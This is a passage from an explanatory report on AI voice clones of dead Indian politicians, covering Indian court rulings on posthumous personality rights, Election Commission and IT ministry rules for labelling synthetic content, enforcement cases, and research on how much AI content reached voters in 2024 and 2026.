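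Both rulings were interim decisions on whether to restrain a film before trial. The most recent of the three main decisions was a final order. In November 2025, Shah Bano's daughter tried to block the film *Haq*. Shah Bano's claim for maintenance from her husband had led to a landmark Supreme Court judgment in 1985. In *Ms. Siddiqua Begum Khan Versus Union of India and Others* (2025), the Madhya Pradesh High Court followed the Madras and Delhi decisions and held that the daughter had inherited no right of privacy from her mother.

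Rai (2023), in *Taking Publicity and Privacy to the Grave*, notes one exception, a 2010 Gujarat High Court ruling in favour of a descendant. The judge who first heard Jayakumar's case declined to follow it, fearing that distant relatives "would emerge from the wood work" and end artistic freedom. Other Indian commentators want publicity rights to pass to heirs as property. Rai replies that the right grew out of privacy, which is personal, and that treating it as property could let someone else gain control of a living person's identity. The courts mostly take Rai's view, but the International Lawyers Network's *personality rights of deceased persons are not heritable* calls the matter "still not entirely settled", because no Indian statute expressly recognises the right.

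None of the three cases involved a voice clone. The judges stressed that the film-makers had drawn on books, news reports or court records that were already public, and two of the productions carried disclaimers calling them fictional. A cloned endorsement has no such source, since nothing on the public record shows Jayalalithaa condemning a government elected after her death. A court could treat that difference as a reason not to follow the film rulings. It would still have to find that somebody had a right to sue, and the rulings on that point apply equally to clones and films.

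This helps makers such as Muonium, but it also undermines what they say about permission. If the rights die with the person, the DMK had no legal power to license Karunanidhi's voice, and it had no better legal claim to Annadurai's than TVK did. Makers of such clones may have nothing to license except any copyright in old recordings. Techdirt asks whether the dead should have rights "perhaps laid down in their wills". A politician could leave instructions, and Hari Shankar noted that Rajput's father never claimed to have his son's authority to act for him. But on the judge's reasoning, no right would survive for that authority to cover.

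Defamation law gives the dead only narrow protection. Al Jazeera notes that Indian law protects dead people against defamation, which is consistent with the Madras ruling because that protection is criminal. Under section 499 of the Indian Penal Code, in force during the 2024 election, a statement about a dead person could be defamatory if it would have harmed them in life and its author meant to hurt their family's feelings. A civil claim for damages ends when the person suing dies, as the Madras judges noted. The criminal rule might cover an abusive fake, but it does not cover a clone that flatters the dead leader and has the family's approval. Even the TVK video insulted the DMK rather than Annadurai.

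Living people have done much better in court. The Bombay High Court granted the singer Asha Bhosle interim protection against AI tools that convert any voice into hers, according to Verdictum's *Conversion Of Voice Into That Of Celebrity Violates Personality Rights*. In January 2026 the Delhi High Court ordered a studio and hosting platforms to take down deepfakes of Akira Nandan, and Hogan Lovells' *Akira Nandan v. Sambhawaami Studios LLP & Ors* notes that he qualified for protection without being a celebrity. Muonium therefore probably took a bigger legal risk by cloning Modi than by cloning Karunanidhi.

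The limits of personality rights are disputed even for living people. *Broad 'Personality Rights' Claims Risk Free Speech* (Thapliyal, 2026) reports that Gautam Bhatia, a lawyer advising the Delhi High Court, argued in October 2026 against broad orders based on personality rights alone. A month later, a judge of the same court observed that merely using someone's identity is not unlawful, according to *Personality Rights Not A Single Cause Of Action* (Thapliyal, 2026). If judges narrow the right for living people, heirs will find it even harder to build a claim for the dead.

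### The dispute over Balasubrahmanyam's voice

The uncertainty matters to Muonium because of its early experiment with the dead singer S. P. Balasubrahmanyam. After quoting Nayagam on that clip, Shukla adds that "this particular use" of AI for the singer's voice "is under a legal dispute". A reader would conclude that someone had taken action against Muonium.

The documented dispute concerns *Keedaa Cola*. The singer's son, S. P. Charan, sent a legal notice dated 18 January 2024 to the film's makers and its composer, Vivek Sagar, who had acknowledged in a YouTube interview that he used the voice. The News Minute's *SPB's voice recreated through AI in Telugu film, family serves legal notice* reports that Charan sought an apology, damages and a share of the royalties. South First's *Singer SP Charan files case against 'Keedaa Cola' director Tharun Bhascker* (2024) puts the damages at 10 million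 rupees, about $120,000. Neither report mentions Muonium. Shukla names no claimant or court, but she most likely had this film in mind.

Charan accepted the technology and said he appreciated hearing his father's voice brought back, but he objected to its commercial use without the family's knowledge. By contrast, the composer A. R. Rahman had obtained permission from the families of two dead singers, Bamba Bakya and Shahul Hameed, before recreating their voices for *Lal Salaam*, and paid them. Charan's lawyer told South First that fans were free to recreate Balasubrahmanyam's voice, but that films and other commercial projects needed permission and had to give credit. Muonium's song does not fit neatly into either category, because it was a fan experiment that brought in paying customers.

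## Whether labels and rules work and whether the videos sway voters

Indian courts give heirs little control over a dead leader's voice, so the practical limits on political clones come from the police, the IT ministry and the Election Commission, which runs India's elections. Nayagam and Jadoun say their work differs from deception because it is labelled and the client approves it, but that distinction helps voters only if somebody can enforce it. The best-known criminal case of the 2024 campaign, over a fake speech by Home Minister Amit Shah, shows how hard it is to write rules about AI.

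### The doctored Amit Shah speech

India reserves a share of public jobs and college places for disadvantaged groups. In the original speech, Shah promised to abolish a quota for Muslims in Telangana. Someone altered the recording so that he seemed to want to abolish all such quotas, according to Udayavani's *Amit Shah fake video case* (2024), a report from the news agency PTI. Shah posted both versions on X and accused the opposition Congress party of making the fake. The Irish Times (2024) noted that he offered no evidence.

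A cybercrime unit in Shah's ministry filed the complaint, and police arrested at least nine people within days, six of them from Congress. On 3 May Delhi Police arrested Arun Reddy, who ran an X account called "Spirit of Congress", for allegedly uploading and circulating the video. A court had granted him bail by 13 May, according to the OECD's *Delhi court grants bail in Amit Shah deepfake video case* (2024).

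The video was probably not a deepfake. The OECD and Deccan Herald (2024) call it one, but The Irish Times and Udayavani describe edits to a real speech, which anyone can make with ordinary software. Fact-checkers said in BusinessWorld's *'Cheapfakes', not deepfakes, spread election lies in India* that most of the election's false videos came from simple edits or misleading captions. A rule requiring labels on AI content would not cover those videos.

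The arrests seem to have frightened commercial makers. For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed 37 people in India in June 2024, including political consultants, influencers, fact-checkers and lawyers. Several founders of AI startups said legal worries had led them to reject "unethical" requests. Jadoun described the uproar over a deepfake of the actress Rashmika Mandanna, when Modi spoke against the technology: "I thought my business was over." He later put a visible watermark on his work. Nayagam's refusals, which NBC News also linked to the arrests, fit this pattern. But the threat works best on people with a reputation and a business to lose. Daepp and colleagues found that anonymous troll groups and operators outside India faced much less restraint.

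Enforcement also depends on whom a video mocks. In May 2024, police in Kolkata threatened people who shared a synthetic video that showed Mamata Banerjee, then chief minister of West Bengal, dancing. Modi called a similar video of himself a "delight". In *Synthetic Media in Elections and Politics in India* (2026), the policy researcher Prateek Waghre interprets Modi's reply as political one-upmanship. A small studio could therefore face police action in one state for the kind of clip that was treated as a joke in another.

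### From a three-hour deadline to a ten per cent label

The Election Commission issued its first advisory on deepfakes on 6 May 2024, after two of the seven phases of voting. The Election Commission of India's *ECI directs responsible and ethical use of social media platforms* (2024) told parties to remove fake content within three hours of learning about it, warn the party members responsible, and report unlawful posts and fake accounts to the platforms. The advisory created no new offence but pointed to existing law, including the Information Technology Act, the penal code and the Model Code of Conduct, which sets rules for parties during a campaign.

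Accounts differ on what prompted the Commission's advisory. Deccan Herald reported it alongside the fake videos of Shah, the Congress leader Rahul Gandhi and two film stars. BOOM's *ECI Cracks Down On Deepfakes, Sets 3-Hour Deadline For Fake Content Removal* mentions a BJP delegation that had demanded urgent measures a week before. Waghre traces the advisory to a lawyers' petition in the Delhi High Court. The judges declined to make policy mid-election but, NDTV reported, asked the Commission to decide on the lawyers' request by 6 May. The advisory came out that day, so the petition probably explains its timing. The Shah video may well explain why the Commission was ready to act, though its press note mentions only "certain violations" and names neither the video nor the court.

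The advisory was unclear about approved clones. One passage warns against deepfakes that "distort information or propagate misinformation", which would not cover a labelled tribute. Another tells parties to refrain from publishing deepfake audio and video, with no exception for approved ones. Read literally, that would have covered the Karunanidhi speech. BOOM took the narrower reading and noted that the Commission had not banned AI tools. Waghre points out that the Commission also never defined what counted as notifying a party, so it was unclear when the three hours began.

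An early test of the deadline came in November 2024. On the eve of polling in the western state of Maharashtra, the BJP's official account posted what it said were leaked recordings implicating a rival politician in a scam. Analyses by BOOM and another fact-checker, Logically Facts, suggested that at least three of the clips were AI-generated. Waghre found no public sign that the Commission had acted, and the posts were still up in January 2026. This is stronger evidence against the rules than the Shah case, because a party's own account posted the clips, which is exactly what the advisory covered.

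On 16 January 2025 the Commission added a requirement that parties label AI-made or significantly altered campaign material with words such as "AI-Generated" or "Synthetic Content", according to The Pioneer's *EC issues advisory on use of AI in poll campaigning* (2025). A third advisory, issued on 24 October 2025 ahead of the Bihar state election, says the label must cover at least 10 per cent of the visible display, at the top of the screen in a video, or the first 10 per cent of an audio clip, as quoted in The Morung Express' *ECI asks Bihar parties to disclose if campaign content is AI-generated*. Parties must also name whoever generated the content and keep internal records of it. The notice would last 48 seconds in an audio version of Karunanidhi's eight-minute speech and three seconds in a half-minute phone call.

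These standards can be checked and are far more exact than the stamp Nayagam and Jadoun promised in their manifesto. A band across a tenth of the screen would also have been hard for Frieda Devadasan to miss during her tea break, unless the news channel had cropped it out. But the advisories are addressed to parties, not news channels.

The October advisory also warned parties against misrepresenting anyone's identity, appearance or voice without consent, Joy (2025) reported in Deccan Herald. It is unclear how this applies to the dead. Karunanidhi could not consent, so under a strict reading, no party can meet the condition for him. But a party could argue that a labelled clone with an approved script misrepresents nobody. Brazil's electoral court avoided the problem in February 2024 by banning synthetic audio and video that helps or harms a candidate, whether the person shown is living or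 dead, and even if that person agreed. India's Commission has tried to allow approved videos and stop misleading ones, so someone has to judge each video.

The Election Commission has little power to punish those it rules against. Its authority comes from the constitution, but its labelling rule is an advisory, not a statute, and the stated consequence of breaking it is that the content must be taken down. Campaigns must get official clearance before running political advertisements on electronic and social media, but *Social Media fake news and hate speech* (2024), a set of training slides from Delhi's chief electoral officer, says that ordinary posts do not count as advertisements, even when a party or candidate uploads them. Under that guidance, a party needs a certificate to pay to promote a clone, but not to post the same video on its own page.

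### The 2026 IT Rules

The IT ministry's amendments to the Information Technology Rules have more legal force. The ministry notified them under the Information Technology Act on 10 February 2026, and they took effect ten days later, Bar and Bench (2026) reported. They bind platforms rather than political parties. A large social media company must ask users before publication whether their material is synthetic and use technical tools to check the answer, according to BestMediaInfo (2026). Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026) adds that synthetic material must carry a label and information about its origin. Platforms must remove unlawful content within three hours, down from 36, once a court or competent authority flags it.

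The ministry proposed a 10 per cent label in its October 2025 draft, two days before the Commission adopted the same figure. The final rules dropped the figure and require a prominent label. So the precise standard is in the advisory, which carries no penalty, and what counts as prominent under the enforceable rules is open to dispute.

Critics of the draft had called the fixed percentage arbitrary, and Waghre lists several deeper complaints. Some lawyers doubted that the ministry could regulate generative AI tools through rules written for intermediaries, which are services that carry other people's content. The same doubt seems to apply to a studio such as Muonium, which gives a finished file to a client and hosts nothing. Others feared that vague terms would lead platforms to remove lawful speech as a precaution. The final rules do little to address this concern, since Outlook Business'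 *Meity Notifies IT Rules to Curb Deepfakes and AI-Generated Content* explains that a platform keeps its legal immunity when it takes material down under them. A company with three hours to decide about a political parody therefore has good reason to delete it.

People who intend to deceive will not declare their uploads, so catching them depends on detection. The OECD recorded that the scam deepfakes of Vijay, which directed viewers to a WhatsApp number, were circulating on Facebook more than six months after the rules took effect. Tamil Nadu's cybercrime police opened a case. By then, voters had been through one state election under the rules.

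### Tamil Nadu votes under the new rules

Tamil Nadu voted on 23 April 2026. A month earlier its chief electoral officer, Archana Patnaik, repeated the 10 per cent label and the three-hour limit, and said that recognised parties must submit advertisements for clearance at least three days before broadcast. According to ThePrint's *Misleading, unlawful AI-generated political ads will be taken down* (2026), she prohibited content that misrepresents a person without consent "and is likely to mislead voters". This wording is more favourable to the makers of clones than the October advisory, because content must meet both conditions to be prohibited. A clearly labelled clone of Karunanidhi would probably be allowed.

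Every party used AI for campaign songs, political sources told Khaleej Times, and many also courted Tamil expatriates in the Gulf through TikTok and other platforms. The most striking display was a hologram of Vijay in Kumbakonam. R. Vinoth, the local candidate, said that a firm had suggested it after he asked about using AI, and added approvingly that people were viewing it "as though it is his real self". Vijay was alive and Vinoth was his party's candidate, so there is little doubt that he consented to the hologram, but no report describes a label on it. Platform rules could not have helped, because a hologram can be shown to a crowd without being uploaded. If the demand Nayagam predicts comes, he may find that the rules cover live events least.

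Four days before the vote, the Election Commission of India announced in *General Elections and bye-elections 2026* (2026) that officials had acted on more than 11,000 social media posts and links since 15 March, by removing them, opening police cases or publishing rebuttals. The figure covers elections in Assam, Kerala, Puducherry and West Bengal as well as Tamil Nadu, and it includes breaches of the Model Code, threats to public order and false claims about the voting process. The Commission did not say how many of the posts involved AI, how many lacked a label or how quickly they were removed.

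Fact-checkers at The Quint, an Indian news site, identified at least 19 AI-generated election videos that circulated in Tamil Nadu and three other states between January and April 2026. Neither the accounts that posted them nor the platforms had labelled any of them, and several came from official party accounts. Nineteen videos selected by fact-checkers are not enough to estimate a compliance rate, and some predate the amended rules. But the Commission already required the parties that posted them to label them. India seems to have a workable definition of a properly labelled clone but no dependable way to make parties follow it.

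### How much AI content voters saw

Measurements from around the 2024 election suggest that AI made up a small part of what voters saw, which would make poor enforcement matter less. The most direct evidence comes from *Generative AI and Political Discourse*, by Kiran Garimella, a researcher at Rutgers University. About 400 people in three villages in central and northern India donated data from more than 1,000 WhatsApp groups. Garimella took some 2,000 items that WhatsApp had marked "forwarded many times" between August and October 2023 and had each one examined by hand. Fewer than a dozen, or about half of one per cent, were recognisably AI-generated, including invented pictures of a new railway station and a video of a muscular Hindu monk abusing Muslims.

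The sample was not representative, and it predates the campaign by several months. During the voting, Garimella told BusinessWorld that "maybe 1%" of the content he had seen was AI-generated. Google's Project Shakti, which fact-checked election stories, found that 2 per cent of those it reviewed involved deepfakes or other AI content, according to Tech Policy Press. Dhanuraj, Harilal and Solomon reviewed 1,536 news articles from January to June 2024 and found 62 separate AI-related cases. These sources counted different things, and fact-checkers and reporters choose what to look at, but none found a large amount of AI content. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) found that most deepfakes reached small audiences, although realistic fabricated images drew more engagement than most political categories.

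The WhatsApp figures largely miss Muonium's kind of work because Garimella could find only what people forwarded repeatedly. A voter has no reason to forward a cloned voice message that greets them by name, and a phone call cannot be forwarded. iToConnect's 25 million AI calls would not appear in such a sample, and neither would a speech on television. The studies are good evidence that viral AI fakes were rare, but they provide little information about how many people heard a sanctioned clone.

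Researchers also disagree about why the fakes were rare. Daepp and colleagues attribute this to fear of the law, the value of a good reputation and the difficulty of making a false clip fit what people already know. Waghre thinks the limits of the tools and of the parties' own capacity held parties back, "rather than restraint". He points out that 15 organisations and more than 200 individuals asked Indian parties in February 2024 to promise not to make deceptive synthetic media, and that none did. If he is right, fakes will become more common as the tools improve.

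Later events support Waghre's view, at least about parties. The fact-checking site Alt News described 2025 as a year in which AI "supercharged" disinformation, and Waghre documents official BJP accounts that repeatedly posted synthetic material demonising Muslims, little if any of it labelled as the Commission required. Concern for reputation may still restrain a studio that gives interviews under its own name, but it has done little to restrain a party whose supporters like the message.

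### Whether a familiar voice changes votes

Amber Sinha and Devika Malik, who both raised ethical objections to cloning the dead, still expect a familiar leader to help a message spread. The political commentator Sumanth Raman, the campaign consultant Diggaj Mogra and the political scientist Sandeep Shastri doubt that the videos influence voters much. These views are partly about different things, since millions of people can watch and share a video without changing their votes. The Karunanidhi video certainly spread, but that doesn't show whether it persuaded anyone.

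Through interviews, Daepp, Joyojeet Pal and their colleagues found that Indian campaigns and creators used AI mainly to promote their own side and to persuade, with deception a lesser aim. They sort AI portrayals by whether they flatter or attack and by whether the use of AI is obvious or hidden. Flattering portrayals that are obviously AI are "soft fakes", such as cartoonish images of Modi with religious symbols. Flattering portrayals that hide the use of AI are "auth fakes", which the candidates shown have authorised, such as speeches dubbed into other languages. They reserve "deepfake" for attacks that hide the use of AI.

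The Karunanidhi video fits none of these neatly. It flattered Stalin and carried a label, which makes it a soft fake, but it was a serious imitation that at least one viewer took for real footage. A party authorised it, but Karunanidhi himself did not. This suggests that whether AI use is "obvious" depends on the audience as well as the maker, and a label makes it obvious only to people who notice the label.

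Even then, a label may not weaken the message. The political consultant Ritwick Shrivastav told the researchers that his team had made an AI image of a candidate look cartoonish so that nobody would mistake it for a photograph. People who understood the story it told, he said, "do not care whether the image is real". If he is right, disclosure can stop a clone from deceiving people without reducing its emotional appeal, which is roughly what the DMK wanted from its clone of Karunanidhi. But Shrivastav sells campaign work, and this was his own belief about voters. The researchers acknowledge that they spoke mostly to experts and elites and that somebody still needs to study audiences. They also did their Indian fieldwork in Bangalore, Delhi and Mumbai, not in Tamil Nadu.

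*Pyrite or Panic*, the Carnegie Endowment's 2025 study (Wilde 2025), argues that stronger institutions offer a better safeguard against deepfakes than digital tools, but it does not measure how deepfakes affect Indian voters. No known study has measured the effect of the Karunanidhi video, and no known experiment has tested a labelled clone of a dead politician on people who remember him. Researchers could randomly assign Tamil voters to watch the clone with a label, the clone without one, or a living party speaker delivering the same script, and then ask them all what they think of Stalin and how they plan to vote. Comparing the responses of those who watched the clone with those who watched the speaker would show how much Karunanidhi's face and voice added to the words.

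The election result cannot replace such an experiment. The DMK's alliance won all 39 of Tamil Nadu's parliamentary seats in 2024, but it had won 38 of them in 2019 without a clone. The AIADMK used Jayalalithaa's cloned voice in 2024 and won no seats. The book-launch video aired on several news channels nearly three months before polling day, so no district was left unexposed to compare with the rest. The people most likely to watch it to the end were probably already DMK supporters.

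The 2026 result is just as hard to interpret. Vijay's party, which had released the Annadurai clone and campaigned by hologram, took power at its first attempt, but Vijay was also one of the state's most popular film stars. In September, one of his ministers blamed the party's failure to win a full majority on the revision of the voter rolls, DT Next reported.
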